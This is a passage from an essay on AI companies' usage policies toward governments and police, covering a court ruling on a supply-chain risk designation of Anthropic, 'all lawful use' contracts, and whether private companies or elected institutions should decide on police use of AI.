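In August a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the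 case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument has merit beyond this case. An army that depends on a model needs it to work in a crisis, and a supplier that can change or withdraw the model has power over military decisions without being accountable to voters. A government fighting an insurgency could make the same argument about a foreign company that can switch off the government's cameras. But companies need this control to enforce their usage policies.

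The Pentagon also had other suppliers, including OpenAI, whose contract allowed "all lawful use". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that this is a weak limit, because American laws on domestic surveillance have wide loopholes and the department can rewrite many of its own rules. OpenAI maintains that its contract protects against later changes. An "all lawful use" clause would restrain the police even less in a country where the government can change the law at will.

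A fragile state has much less power to punish an American AI company, since losing one small police contract would cost the company little. The company can therefore refuse the government more easily, but this also gives the government a reason to choose an open model that no foreign supplier can withdraw.

### Who should decide

None of these cases shows that a usage policy changed how police in a fragile state behave. Microsoft's withdrawal comes closest, because it concerned people in a territory affected by conflict, but its known effect was to change where the recordings were stored. Other changes may have gone unnoticed. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, note that repression across borders is hard to document, partly because victims who report it take risks. If a police force dropped a plan after an AI company rejected its application, the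 public would probably never hear of it.

Some critics object that private companies should not decide how elected governments police their countries. Suppose a parliament responds to bombings by allowing face searches with a judge's warrant. If a company in California refuses to supply the police, it puts its own judgement above the elected lawmakers', and local voters cannot remove its managers. OpenAI partly agrees, arguing in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

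A company that refuses a customer does not change the country's laws, and the police can look for another supplier. The objection that companies should not overrule governments would be stronger if only a few companies had good enough models. It is weakest for rulers such as the Taliban, whom voters cannot remove. Kenya is harder to judge because its government is elected but its security forces have killed protesters.

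A company could leave more of the decision to local institutions by supplying police only where judges and inspectors oversee the searches. It would still have to assess whether those judges and inspectors were independent. If it published the names of the police forces it approved and the conditions it set, local courts, journalists and voters could challenge that assessment.
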